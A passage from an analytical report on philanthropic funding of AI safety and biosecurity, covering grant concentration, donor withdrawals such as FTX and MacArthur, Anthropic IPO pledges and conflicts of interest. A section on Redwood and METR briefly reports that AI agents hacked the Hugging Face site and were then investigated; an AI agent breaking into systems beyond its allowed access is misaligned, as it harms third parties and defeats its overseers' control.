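The 68 percent figure is rough because the contributor classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors. Open Philanthropy also published grants late and left some out. If the database held only half the money granted, and none of the rest was for evaluations, the true share would be 34 percent. Most of the evaluation grants came from one request for proposals on benchmarks, so the figure reflects the timing of that request as well as a preference for evaluations. According to Open Philanthropy, the Algorithmic Research Group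 received one of the year's evaluation grants, $1,052,500 to build tests of language models.

The fall in other technical funding was probably real, though, because the funder later said something similar. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and said it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that AISTOF, a much smaller fund, had made independent grants in the meantime.

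Open Philanthropy had also supported Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests built at Stanford, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Evaluators now use both to check advanced models before release, so the funding produced useful benchmarks. Their use doesn't address the worry that people will release a model despite bad results.

Coefficient doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of its 2025 or 2026 grants by research area. The 2025 call for proposals, which favored topics such as deceptive models and attacks on safeguards, had a larger budget than all the 2024 funding the contributor had found. Some of Coefficient's 2026 grants differ even more from the earlier pattern. They went to the alignment organization Resolution, to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist, and to Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians.

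Together these three grants come to about $240 million. If Coefficient commits $1 billion to AI safety this year, evaluations and benchmarks would have to receive nearly nine-tenths of the remaining money to reach 68 percent again. They can't be getting that much, because the remaining money also pays for computer security and for training new researchers, so the 2024 emphasis on evaluations didn't last.

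A few people at one organization were enough to change the composition of the field's largest portfolio in both 2024 and 2026. One call for proposals produced most of the pattern in 2024, and in 2026 the $160 million grant to Resolution alone is nearly six times the total recorded in the earlier analysis. A doctoral student who chose a topic in 2024 because there was money for benchmarks may not graduate until 2029, and the funder's emphasis has already changed.

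Donors' preferences also shape the field. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it sometimes found excellent projects that Good Ventures chose not to support, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. It said the grants it could recommend to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to make the gap sound large. But if even the lower figure is right, some good work went unfunded because the couple behind Good Ventures didn't want to support it and no other donor had stepped in.

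Funders can also influence research through the way they define a subject. An applicant can dispute whether a project meets a funder's criteria much more easily than whether the funder has defined the subject correctly. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving. AI safety is one of the paper's cases.

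Coefficient influences what researchers work on but does not govern it, because general support leaves many choices to grantees, and public and corporate money pays for some of the same research. Its decisions matter most for independent organizations and people starting out, who have few other sources of funding.

### When the funder is wrong, and when it is right

Lentzos thinks the focus on GCBRs is both dominant and mistaken. She had made related criticisms before Open Philanthropy became important in the field. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), she objected to Gates's warnings about bioterrorism. In 2014 she had argued that synthetic biology is difficult, that even experts struggle to make pathogens more dangerous, and that terrorists have shown little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. In her view, one danger of focusing on terrorists is that it draws attention away from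 governments.

Proponents of prioritizing extreme risks concede part of this, and the two sides disagree less about governments than about terrorists. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper co-written by Coefficient's Andrew Snyder-Beattie, says there is no evidence that any government has tried to build a biological weapon that could cause extinction. But it argues that deterrence might give governments a reason to try, and it discusses the Soviet program at some length.

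They disagree more about what to do with low probabilities. Suppose an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is 1,000 times as likely as one that kills a billion. The larger outbreak still accounts for ten times as many expected deaths, so Lentzos could be right that catastrophes are among the least likely events in biosecurity, and a funder could still be right to concentrate on them. But nobody has observed such a catastrophe, and an honest estimate of its probability could easily be wrong by a factor of 20. If the larger outbreak is actually 20,000 times less likely than the smaller one, funders should spend more on the smaller one.

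AI has weakened the argument that starting a pandemic is too technically difficult for terrorists. Open Philanthropy cites a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that AI systems as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would increase the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months. However, the survey records opinions about the risk, and the models' test scores don't measure whether terrorists want to start a pandemic.

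Another objection is moral, and better estimates wouldn't remove it. *Four moral models of global health security*, based on interviews with practitioners, describes a "threat model" that focuses on large outbreaks, laboratory accidents and bioterrorism. This model attracts most of the moral criticism because people see it as reflecting the priorities of rich countries. A government in a poor country might agree with every probability in Coefficient's plan and still spend its money on clinics.

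Suppose, however, that the funder is right. It can still do harm by putting too much money into its best idea. Imagine two approaches to making AI safe, with these invented chances of success:

| | Full budget | Half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 60% | 50% |
| Approach B | 40% | 35% |

Even a funder who correctly judges that approach A is better has a higher chance of success by supporting both approaches. Giving A all the money has a 60 percent chance of success. Splitting the money gives a 67.5 percent chance that at least one approach works, if they succeed or fail independently.

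The benefit of splitting the money depends on the two approaches being truly different and on half a budget buying a useful amount of research. If B can work only when A does, splitting the money lowers the chance of success to 50 percent. If half the money cut the chances to 30 percent for A and 15 percent for B, splitting would succeed only about 40 percent of the time. This may happen with approaches that need an expensive laboratory or a large team. Funding a variety of approaches is usually worthwhile when several small groups can each make progress, as they can in much theoretical research.

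Researchers who choose their own projects don't produce enough variety either. In his 2024 lecture, Myers explains a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology in use today and an alternative that people might want later. A scientist who improves the alternative may get nothing for it, because a rival could improve it further before there is any demand. Society would still benefit from the first improvement, so scientists spend less time on the alternative than would be best for society. More competition makes the problem worse.

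Funders can strengthen researchers' tendency to follow fashion by paying only for the approach that everyone already favors, or weaken it by supporting people whose work is out of fashion. In the 1960s, many particle physicists on the American west coast pursued the "bootstrap" theory of the strong nuclear force. Partly because they had little contact with those physicists, a group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which became the basis of the standard model.

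Research can also stay varied when scientists find it hard to change topics. A scientist who is too specialized to follow the latest call for proposals will keep working on something else, which is useful if the funder has chosen badly. Most people in AI safety are newcomers without that specialization, so the field lacks this protection.

Research also produces results outside the topic its funder chose. About half of the patents resulting from extra NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, according to work by Azoulay and others that Myers summarizes. Biosecurity money can likewise be useful even if the funder has the wrong threat in mind, since a wastewater system built to find an engineered virus might catch a natural one. Other projects, such as a report on how to regulate mirror bacteria, have fewer other uses.

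A single large funder can deliberately support competing approaches, and Coefficient does this to some extent. But it can only choose among ideas that its staff hear about and think they can judge, and it held conceptual work to a higher standard in its 2025 call for proposals.

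## What happens when a major funder withdraws or fails

Researchers who enter a field because one donor is paying for it are vulnerable if that donor stops, and how badly they are hurt depends on why it stopped. A foundation that plans its exit can warn its grantees and pay them for another year or two. A donor who changes priorities may stay in the field but drop certain subjects. A donor who goes bankrupt gives no warning, and lawyers may try to recover money that grantees have already spent. A donor whose shares fall in value may be unable to afford grantees it still wants to fund, often when other donors have the same problem.

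### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The Sloan Foundation's exit from biosecurity was planned. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security is a larger and more recent example. Nuclear security is much like biosecurity in that it has a small community of policy experts and few private donors, while governments spend vastly more.

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In the 2010s it made the subject one of its "big bets", aiming to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks. An outside evaluation found no clear path to that goal. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field, with final "capstone" grants to support grantees into 2023.

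Philanthropists had been giving nuclear security a little under $50 million a year, roughly a third of it from the MacArthur Foundation. Without MacArthur, the total was closer to $30 million. Some programs had relied on the foundation for more than half their budgets. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised public interest in nuclear war while MacArthur, the field's largest donor, was winding down its funding.

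MacArthur may well have been right that its bet was failing. But the experts it funded could still be useful even if its goal was unrealistic, and many of them did work that had little to do with plutonium stocks. The foundation gave fair notice, which helps only if someone else is willing to fund the work. Longview Philanthropy now runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, according to Manifund, but it has not replaced all the money the field lost.

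### Good Ventures drops some subjects

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. It also said that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. If it was giving about $650 million a year, the cuts came to at most $33 million. They affected work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and on whether AI systems might be sentient. Open Philanthropy's staff arranged final grants and looked for other donors.

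Good Ventures still had money when it withdrew. Dustin Moskovitz explained in public comments that each controversial subject also took up his attention and hurt his reputation, and he declined to list every decision. His reasons are understandable, but grantees whose work was close to the excluded subjects could not tell whether they would lose funding next. Good results or a sympathetic program officer could not protect them, because the objection was to the subject.

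A cut of less than 5 percent of a funder's giving can be most of the budget of an organization that works only on the dropped subject. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, KSL reports. He now expects midsize donors to play an outsize role in animal advocacy. Other funders, including Macroscopic and a private fund at Longview, now support work on AI sentience. These replacements were possible partly because the sums were modest, and nobody could have replaced Good Ventures' whole AI safety budget in the same way.

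### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it might give up to $1 billion. AI safety and biosecurity were among its main funding areas. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, many of them chosen by regrantors, and by September it had committed about $160 million. It seemed to provide a second large funder for people who worried about depending on Open Philanthropy.

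On November 10 the fund's staff resigned together. They said that they could no longer process grants and that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees who had hired people because they were promised a grant now had to pay salaries without it.

Grantees who had already received their money faced a different risk, that the bankruptcy estate would try to take it back. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can often recover payments made to creditors in the 90 days before a company failed, and it can reach back two years or more for fraudulent transfers. A charity is badly placed to resist because, unlike a supplier, it usually gives nothing of equal value in return. FTX's estate also warned recipients of political and other contributions that giving an equal sum to charity would not stop it from seeking the money.

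Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. The Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety group, decided on its own to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

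FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for help, but it also paused most new commitments to work on long-term risks while it decided how far to raise its funding bar. With less money in the field and more applicants, a proposal that would have been funded in October might be rejected in December.

### The donor who can afford less

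Open Philanthropy had a smaller shock that year. In 2021 it had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities that GiveWell recommended. By July 2022 its available assets had fallen by about 40 percent since the start of the year, largely because technology shares fell, and it cut the planned amount to $350 million. GiveWell later raised its funding threshold from eight to ten times the estimated cost-effectiveness of giving cash to poor people.

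GiveWell's charities had done nothing wrong, and the donors' opinion of them hadn't changed. The gap closed as the donors' fortunes recovered. In July 2026 Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to KSL. A fall in asset values is therefore milder for a grantee than a permanent exit, if the grantee has enough savings to last until funding recovers.

### How long an organization can last

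Two hypothetical research groups, A and B, each spend $4 million a year. Group A gets 80 percent of its budget from one donor and has $2 million in reserve, enough for six months. Group B gets 40 percent from one donor and has $6 million in reserve, enough for eighteen months.

If the donor stops at once and nothing else changes, A has to find $3.2 million a year from its reserves and B has to find $1.6 million. The time each can last is

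$$T = \frac{r}{s}$$

where $r$ is the number of months of spending in reserve and $s$ is the share of the budget that has disappeared. Group A lasts 6/0.8, or 7.5 months, and B lasts 18/0.4, or 45 months. B's reserves account for a threefold difference and its lower dependence for a twofold one.

How the donor leaves also matters. The table shows what happens if the donor funds one last year, stops at once, or stops at once and an estate then recovers all of the previous year's gift.

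| | Group A lasts | Group B lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Donor pays for a final year | 19.5 months | 57 months |
| Donor stops at once | 7.5 months | 45 months |
| Donor stops and an estate recovers a year's gift | Insolvent, $1.2 million short | 33 months |

An estate won't always recover everything it claims, and settlements can take a year or more. A's directors can't safely spend the reserves until the claim is resolved, so even an unsuccessful claim could leave the money unavailable when they need it most.

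The figures also assume that neither group cuts its spending. Suppose A expects to need a year to find a new donor. With $2 million in reserve and $800,000 coming from other sources, it must cut spending by 30 percent immediately to last the year. If it waits three months, hoping for good news, it must cut spending by 40 percent for the remaining nine. Staff with other job offers may leave during those three months anyway, and they are likely to include the people a new donor would most want to fund.

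Reserves are the cheaper protection when no second donor exists, but many funders dislike paying for them. Money held in reserve doesn't fund current research, and a program officer comparing grants by their value per dollar will be tempted to give less to an applicant with $6 million saved. Applicants then have a reason to keep their reserves low. General support helps because a grantee can save some of it, whereas a project grant usually has to be spent on the project. Multi-year grants also help if the donor has already transferred the money, but promises of future payment are less reliable, and FTX's turned out to be worth very little.

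### How one dollar can release another

Group B could also protect itself by capping the share of its budget that any one donor pays for. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Open Philanthropy wrote that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding from a single source such as Good Ventures. As a result, a dollar from another donor can allow a grantee to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

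If $c$ is the largest share a grantee will accept from its main donor and $X$ is the money it has from everyone else, the most the main donor can give is

$$M = \frac{c}{1-c}\,X$$

If the main donor's share of funding is capped at 50 percent, each outside dollar allows that donor to give one more dollar. A minority share is less than half, so "about a dollar" is the upper end. With a cap of 40 percent, the donor can give 67 cents more for each outside dollar, and with a cap of one third, 50 cents more.

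This effect is weaker than the one an ordinary matching gift appears to have, because the main donor would probably have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar does 1.5 units of good at this grantee and 1 unit at the main donor's next-best choice. The outside donor's dollar does 1.5 units directly, and moving the main donor's dollar to this grantee adds only 0.5. The total is 2 units, a third more than the outside gift would have done alone, which is worthwhile but far less than double.

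The ceiling also limits growth. Suppose B's ceiling is 40 percent and B has reached it, with $1.6 million from its main donor and $2.4 million from others. The main donor might gladly pay for B to double in size, but B can't accept more from that donor until others give more. To reach $8 million, B needs another $2.4 million from other donors, which would let the main donor add $1.6 million. If they don't give more, B stays at $4 million, however good its ideas are.

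It also works in reverse. If an outside donor withdraws $600,000 and B sticks to its rule, B must also give up $400,000 from its main donor, for a total loss of $1 million. A sensible board would relax the rule for a year or two, but the rule would then be weakest in a crisis, when the group is about to become more dependent on its main donor.

Open Philanthropy occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. These matches make sense if they bring in an independent donor. If the second donor is a fund that Moskovitz also finances, the grantee meets the terms of the match but gains much less protection against his withdrawal.

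### The Anthropic listing and the new donors

Much of the new money that could create these second donors comes from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It had sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

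*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates three streams of expected giving. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. By one estimate, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company matches their gifts with up to three shares for each one pledged. The seven cofounders have promised 80 percent of their own equity, but Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

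The pledges are all in stock, so their value changes every day. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price in October. At the offer price a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. The shares then fell to $73.85 on November 25 and reached $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The table shows what the pledges are worth at each of these prices.

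| Share price | Company fund, staff pledges and matches | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, November 25) | $121 billion | $100 billion |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $122.18 (high, December 3) | $201 billion | $165 billion |

The value of the promised giving rose by about $145 billion in eight days, although no one made a new pledge. It could rise faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value grows by 50 percent above a baseline. Canelakes reports that the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share, 2 percent above the December high. Good or bad news about Anthropic can therefore affect a charity planning around this money through both the share price and the chance of further additions to the fund.

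Little of this money is available yet. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing. Donors can then leave money in a donor-advised fund indefinitely, because the law sets no minimum payout. The Public Benefit Fund has announced no timetable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

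Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, made the best-known forecast before the listing. He estimated in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that donors could give about $40 billion more a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His estimate is based on donors spending a tenth of Nan Ransohoff's $370 billion figure each year.

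The estimate is too uncertain to justify long-term commitments. It assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which OpenAI now hopes to do in 2027, and it covers giving to every cause. It also assumed that a tenth of the assets would be given away each year, which is fast compared with the 5 percent that American law generally requires of private foundations. At 5 percent, the same assets would produce $18.5 billion a year. Berger said his own organization had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the prospective donors are a collection of individuals.

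### Why ten donors can amount to two

AI companies' share prices already affect several of the field's largest funders. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and also holds a lot of cryptocurrency. For several years he promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That minimum was about $24 million for 2023 and $42 million for 2024, and he gave more in both years.

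Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Cari Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Most of their fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient was funding this work long before Anthropic was worth much, so how far the trend goes depends on how much of the field's growth comes from AI company shares.

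Suppose that $N$ donors each give the same amount, that their giving is equally volatile, and that the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. For the purpose of smoothing out ups and downs, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent donors. Ten donors whose giving is uncorrelated count as ten. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and a hundred such donors would still count as fewer than two. Past the first few, another donor with the same kind of shares adds almost nothing. A donor who made a fortune in shipping or supermarkets would add much more.

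Nobody has measured how closely these donors' giving is correlated, and the events of November give mixed evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes Anthropic as widely seen as a proxy for the AI sector, and Anthropic's shares fell with other technology stocks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* calls the fall unwelcome news for OpenAI's planned listing. But on November 23 the Nasdaq rose about 6 percent while Anthropic fell 1.4 percent. The two companies are also rivals, so a customer lost by one may go to the other. Having both Anthropic and OpenAI donors offers some protection if one company does badly, but very little if investors lose faith in AI.

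In 2022 the field's two largest donors got into trouble within months of each other, and falling markets hurt both. Open Philanthropy suffered from the general fall in technology shares. Fraud destroyed FTX, and the decline in cryptocurrency prices helped to expose the shortfall in its accounts.

If a crash makes every donor halve its giving, groups A and B each lose $2 million a year. Group A lasts 12 months and group B lasts 36. B's advantage is now threefold instead of sixfold, and all of it comes from B's larger reserves, because having several donors doesn't protect it from a shock that hits them all.

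Groups that grow quickly during the boom will have the most to lose in a crash. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI employees who care about American AI policy to find only a handful of established advocacy groups, and fears that they will fund those groups past the point where more money helps. A group that triples its staff this way has tripled the payroll it must cover after a crash. Funders could limit the damage by paying for several years in advance while share prices are high. Some can also sell shares now and hold less volatile assets, though a donor who expects the shares to double will be reluctant to do so.

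A few funders are less exposed. According to Manifund, no single donor dominates the Astralis Foundation's pool, and the foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It is still partly exposed to the stock market, since wealthy donors tend to own shares. Wellcome is better protected because its endowment is diversified, but it funds little of the work discussed here.

### Whether a crash would also reduce the need

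A good reply to this concern is that if AI shares collapse, companies will find it harder to raise money for data centers, AI will improve more slowly, and safety researchers will have more time. A market analyst quoted by The Straits Times, who was not discussing philanthropy, said that a slowdown in building data centers would affect how fast Anthropic can develop its models. On this view, donors who hold AI shares will have more money when AI is advancing quickly and their funding is most needed. Some effective altruists recommend such investments for that reason and call the practice mission hedging.

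How well this reply holds depends on what causes the crash. If investors decide that AI will never earn enough to pay for its computers, spending falls and the reply is probably right. But Anthropic's shares could also fall because cheap models that anyone can download take its customers. Donors who hold those shares would then be poorer while powerful AI spread faster and to more people. A serious accident could have a similar effect by frightening investors just as governments began asking for expert advice.

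Timing is also a problem, because a crash can reduce grants within months while existing models keep working. Companies short of cash might cut their safety teams first, or release products sooner to bring in revenue. A laboratory that dismisses its researchers can't reassemble the team when the market recovers two years later, so the damage from a temporary fall in funding could outlast the slowdown in AI development that was supposed to make it harmless.

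The argument that a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the risks along with the funding is weakest for biosecurity, which relies on many of the same donors as AI safety. The fall might delay a future model that could help someone design a pathogen, but it would not reduce the risk from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents or a government weapons program. Masks and air filters would also cost as much as before.

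## Conflicts of interest and political influence

A donor who owns shares in an AI company may give less when the share price falls, and may also judge the company less impartially. For example, someone whose charitable budget depends on Anthropic's value could unintentionally neglect research that would embarrass the company, or could favor laws that mostly burden its competitors.

### Conflict, bias and appearance

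In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's judgment about the interest they are supposed to serve. People can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. The conflict may lead to bias, which is distorted judgment. There is an appearance of bias when reasonable outsiders would suspect bias, whether or not it occurred.

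A program officer who investigates a close friend's project has a conflict of interest but may still reach the right answer. Another may have no conflict but be biased, because she is so attached to one theory that she funds only people who share it. A grant may also give the false impression that the funder owns part of the recipient. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, but according to Forbes India, neither the couple nor the foundation has a stake in the company.

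Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers both actual and perceived conflicts between a person's private interests and their work. Including perceived conflicts is sensible because staff can't prove to a rejected applicant that their judgment was sound. But the policy applies to team members, and its rules mostly concern things like friendships, gifts and personal investments. They are better suited to an employee whose partner runs a grantee than to a donor whose fortune depends on a company a grantee studies.

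### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $30 million in general support over three years. The main purpose was to form a partnership with the laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research.

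Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were a conflict of interest, regardless of anyone's motives.

The advisory role is more worrying than the shared house. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two laboratories best suited to such a partnership, so people who worked for one of the candidates may have helped draw up the shortlist. Their advice was probably right, since an adviser with no ties to either laboratory would very likely have named the same two in 2017. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the public explanation before publication.

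Karnofsky and Tuna normally signed off on grants at the time. Open Philanthropy did not say whether Karnofsky recused himself from this decision, so readers cannot tell whether the organization managed the conflict of interest or only disclosed it.

The evidence of actual bias is thin. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that because OpenAI didn't need the money much, it was mainly getting an endorsement. Favoritism could explain a grant that large, but so could the staff's stated view that if powerful AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organizations working only on safety.

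OpenAI did become that important, but it might have done so without the grant. The grant should be judged by whether Karnofsky changed OpenAI's decisions. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant described Sam Altman's attitude to the arrangement as a relaxed invitation to join in. Another said it is generally hard to establish what difference a board member makes.

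The seat also created a conflict of interest, because a director owes loyalty to the organization, while a funder has to decide whether that organization deserves more money. Coefficient Giving now discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers or share detailed feedback instead.

After the disclosure, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, its closest rival. Karnofsky married Daniela and now works at Anthropic. Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

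### Anthropic shares and mosquito nets

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle. It was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

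After the move, the couple can't spend the gains on themselves. They had already said they would give away the vast majority of their fortune, so personal enrichment was probably never the main danger. But they still have an interest in how much money their philanthropy has, and this stake may have become a large part of it. A funding round in September 2025 valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and its listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If the $500 million estimate used the earlier valuation and the vehicle has kept all its shares, the shares were worth about $4 billion at the offer price, before dilution by new shares. Good Ventures held roughly $10 billion in late 2025.

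If an advocacy group supported by Coefficient got a law passed that lowered Anthropic's value by 10 percent, the couple's philanthropy would lose $400 million on these figures. A conscientious person could worry about that loss because it would mean fewer malaria grants. There is no direct evidence that this worry has affected any grant, but the conflict remains as long as the vehicle holds the shares.

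Coefficient has gone further with its own investments, which it sometimes makes instead of grants because some important safety and biosecurity work happens inside companies. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to donate the equity immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, according to Manifund.

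This is a good design because it passes the shares to an organization with no part in AI policy. A malaria charity may want an AI company's share price to rise, but it doesn't decide who gets money to study that company.

The weakness is that Coefficient also gives the charity cash, and announced $212 million for it in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If Coefficient planned to give another $200 million, but the charity first raised $50 million by selling donated shares, Coefficient could reduce its gift to $150 million and spend the difference elsewhere. It would then benefit from the shares almost as if it had kept them.

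Coefficient seems to be increasing its malaria funding instead, with $2 billion more set aside for malaria grants over 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Still, a funder that wants to do the most good with each dollar ought to give less to a charity that has become richer. Promising to ignore the shares when setting the malaria budget would protect Coefficient's independence but make that budget slightly less efficient.

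The policy also leaves the staff's reputations at stake. An officer who recommended a $20 million investment wants the company to succeed even if someone else owns the shares. The policy applies only "by default", so Coefficient can make exceptions.

### Redwood and the Hugging Face investigation

Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI then let in outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR, so Redwood did not run a separate inquiry inside OpenAI.

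Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Cotra used to make AI safety grants for Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's main donors put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, so a suspicious reader can connect the investigators to an interest in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

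That connection is real but weak. Redwood doesn't own the shares, and nothing suggests that its grant depended on what Greenblatt found. OpenAI had more direct power over the investigators because it controlled their access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at the company for six days. They wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But researchers who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful.

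How much a conflict of interest should reduce a reader's trust depends on which conclusion it favors. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company was negligent before opening a report on the question.

| | Neutral investigator | Investigator biased against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Criticizes a negligent company | 80% | 90% |
| Criticizes a careful company | 10% | 40% |
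| Chance of negligence after a critical report | 89% | 69% |
| Chance of negligence after a favorable report | 18% | 14% |

If Coefficient's connections biased the investigators against OpenAI, their criticism of the company is less convincing and their praise slightly more convincing. Readers who are more concerned about OpenAI's control over access have reason to give extra weight to the criticism.

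METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help most if companies had to grant access under fixed rules, because even a well-funded nonprofit depends on a company's goodwill when the company can choose its investigators.

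### What each safeguard leaves unsolved

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it has to come before people rely on the work. Epoch AI, another Coefficient grantee, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Critics objected that Epoch had waited to disclose the funding (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). By then OpenAI had reported its own model's results on the test. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished an independent evaluation. If Epoch had disclosed the funding promptly, readers would have known about the connection, but they still couldn't have judged from that whether the score was accurate.

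At Coefficient, grant investigators have to list family members, close friends, former employers and other relevant ties, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator. Applicants don't take part in this process, so an applicant whose rival is a close friend of the investigator has to trust that the investigator reported the friendship and that the lawyers chose a suitable remedy.

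Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a decision, but it also removes their expertise. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, the foundation said that he would recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This strict rule takes one of the government's most experienced people away from work he knows well. Recusal also can't help when the whole institution has the conflict. Coefficient can remove one officer from a grant, but it can't withdraw from a field in which it provides more than half the money.

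Selling shares removes a financial interest but leaves friendships and hopes of future gifts. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, while Berger says that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Even if Coefficient and its donors sold every Anthropic share, they would still have reason not to offend people who may soon give away more than $100 billion.

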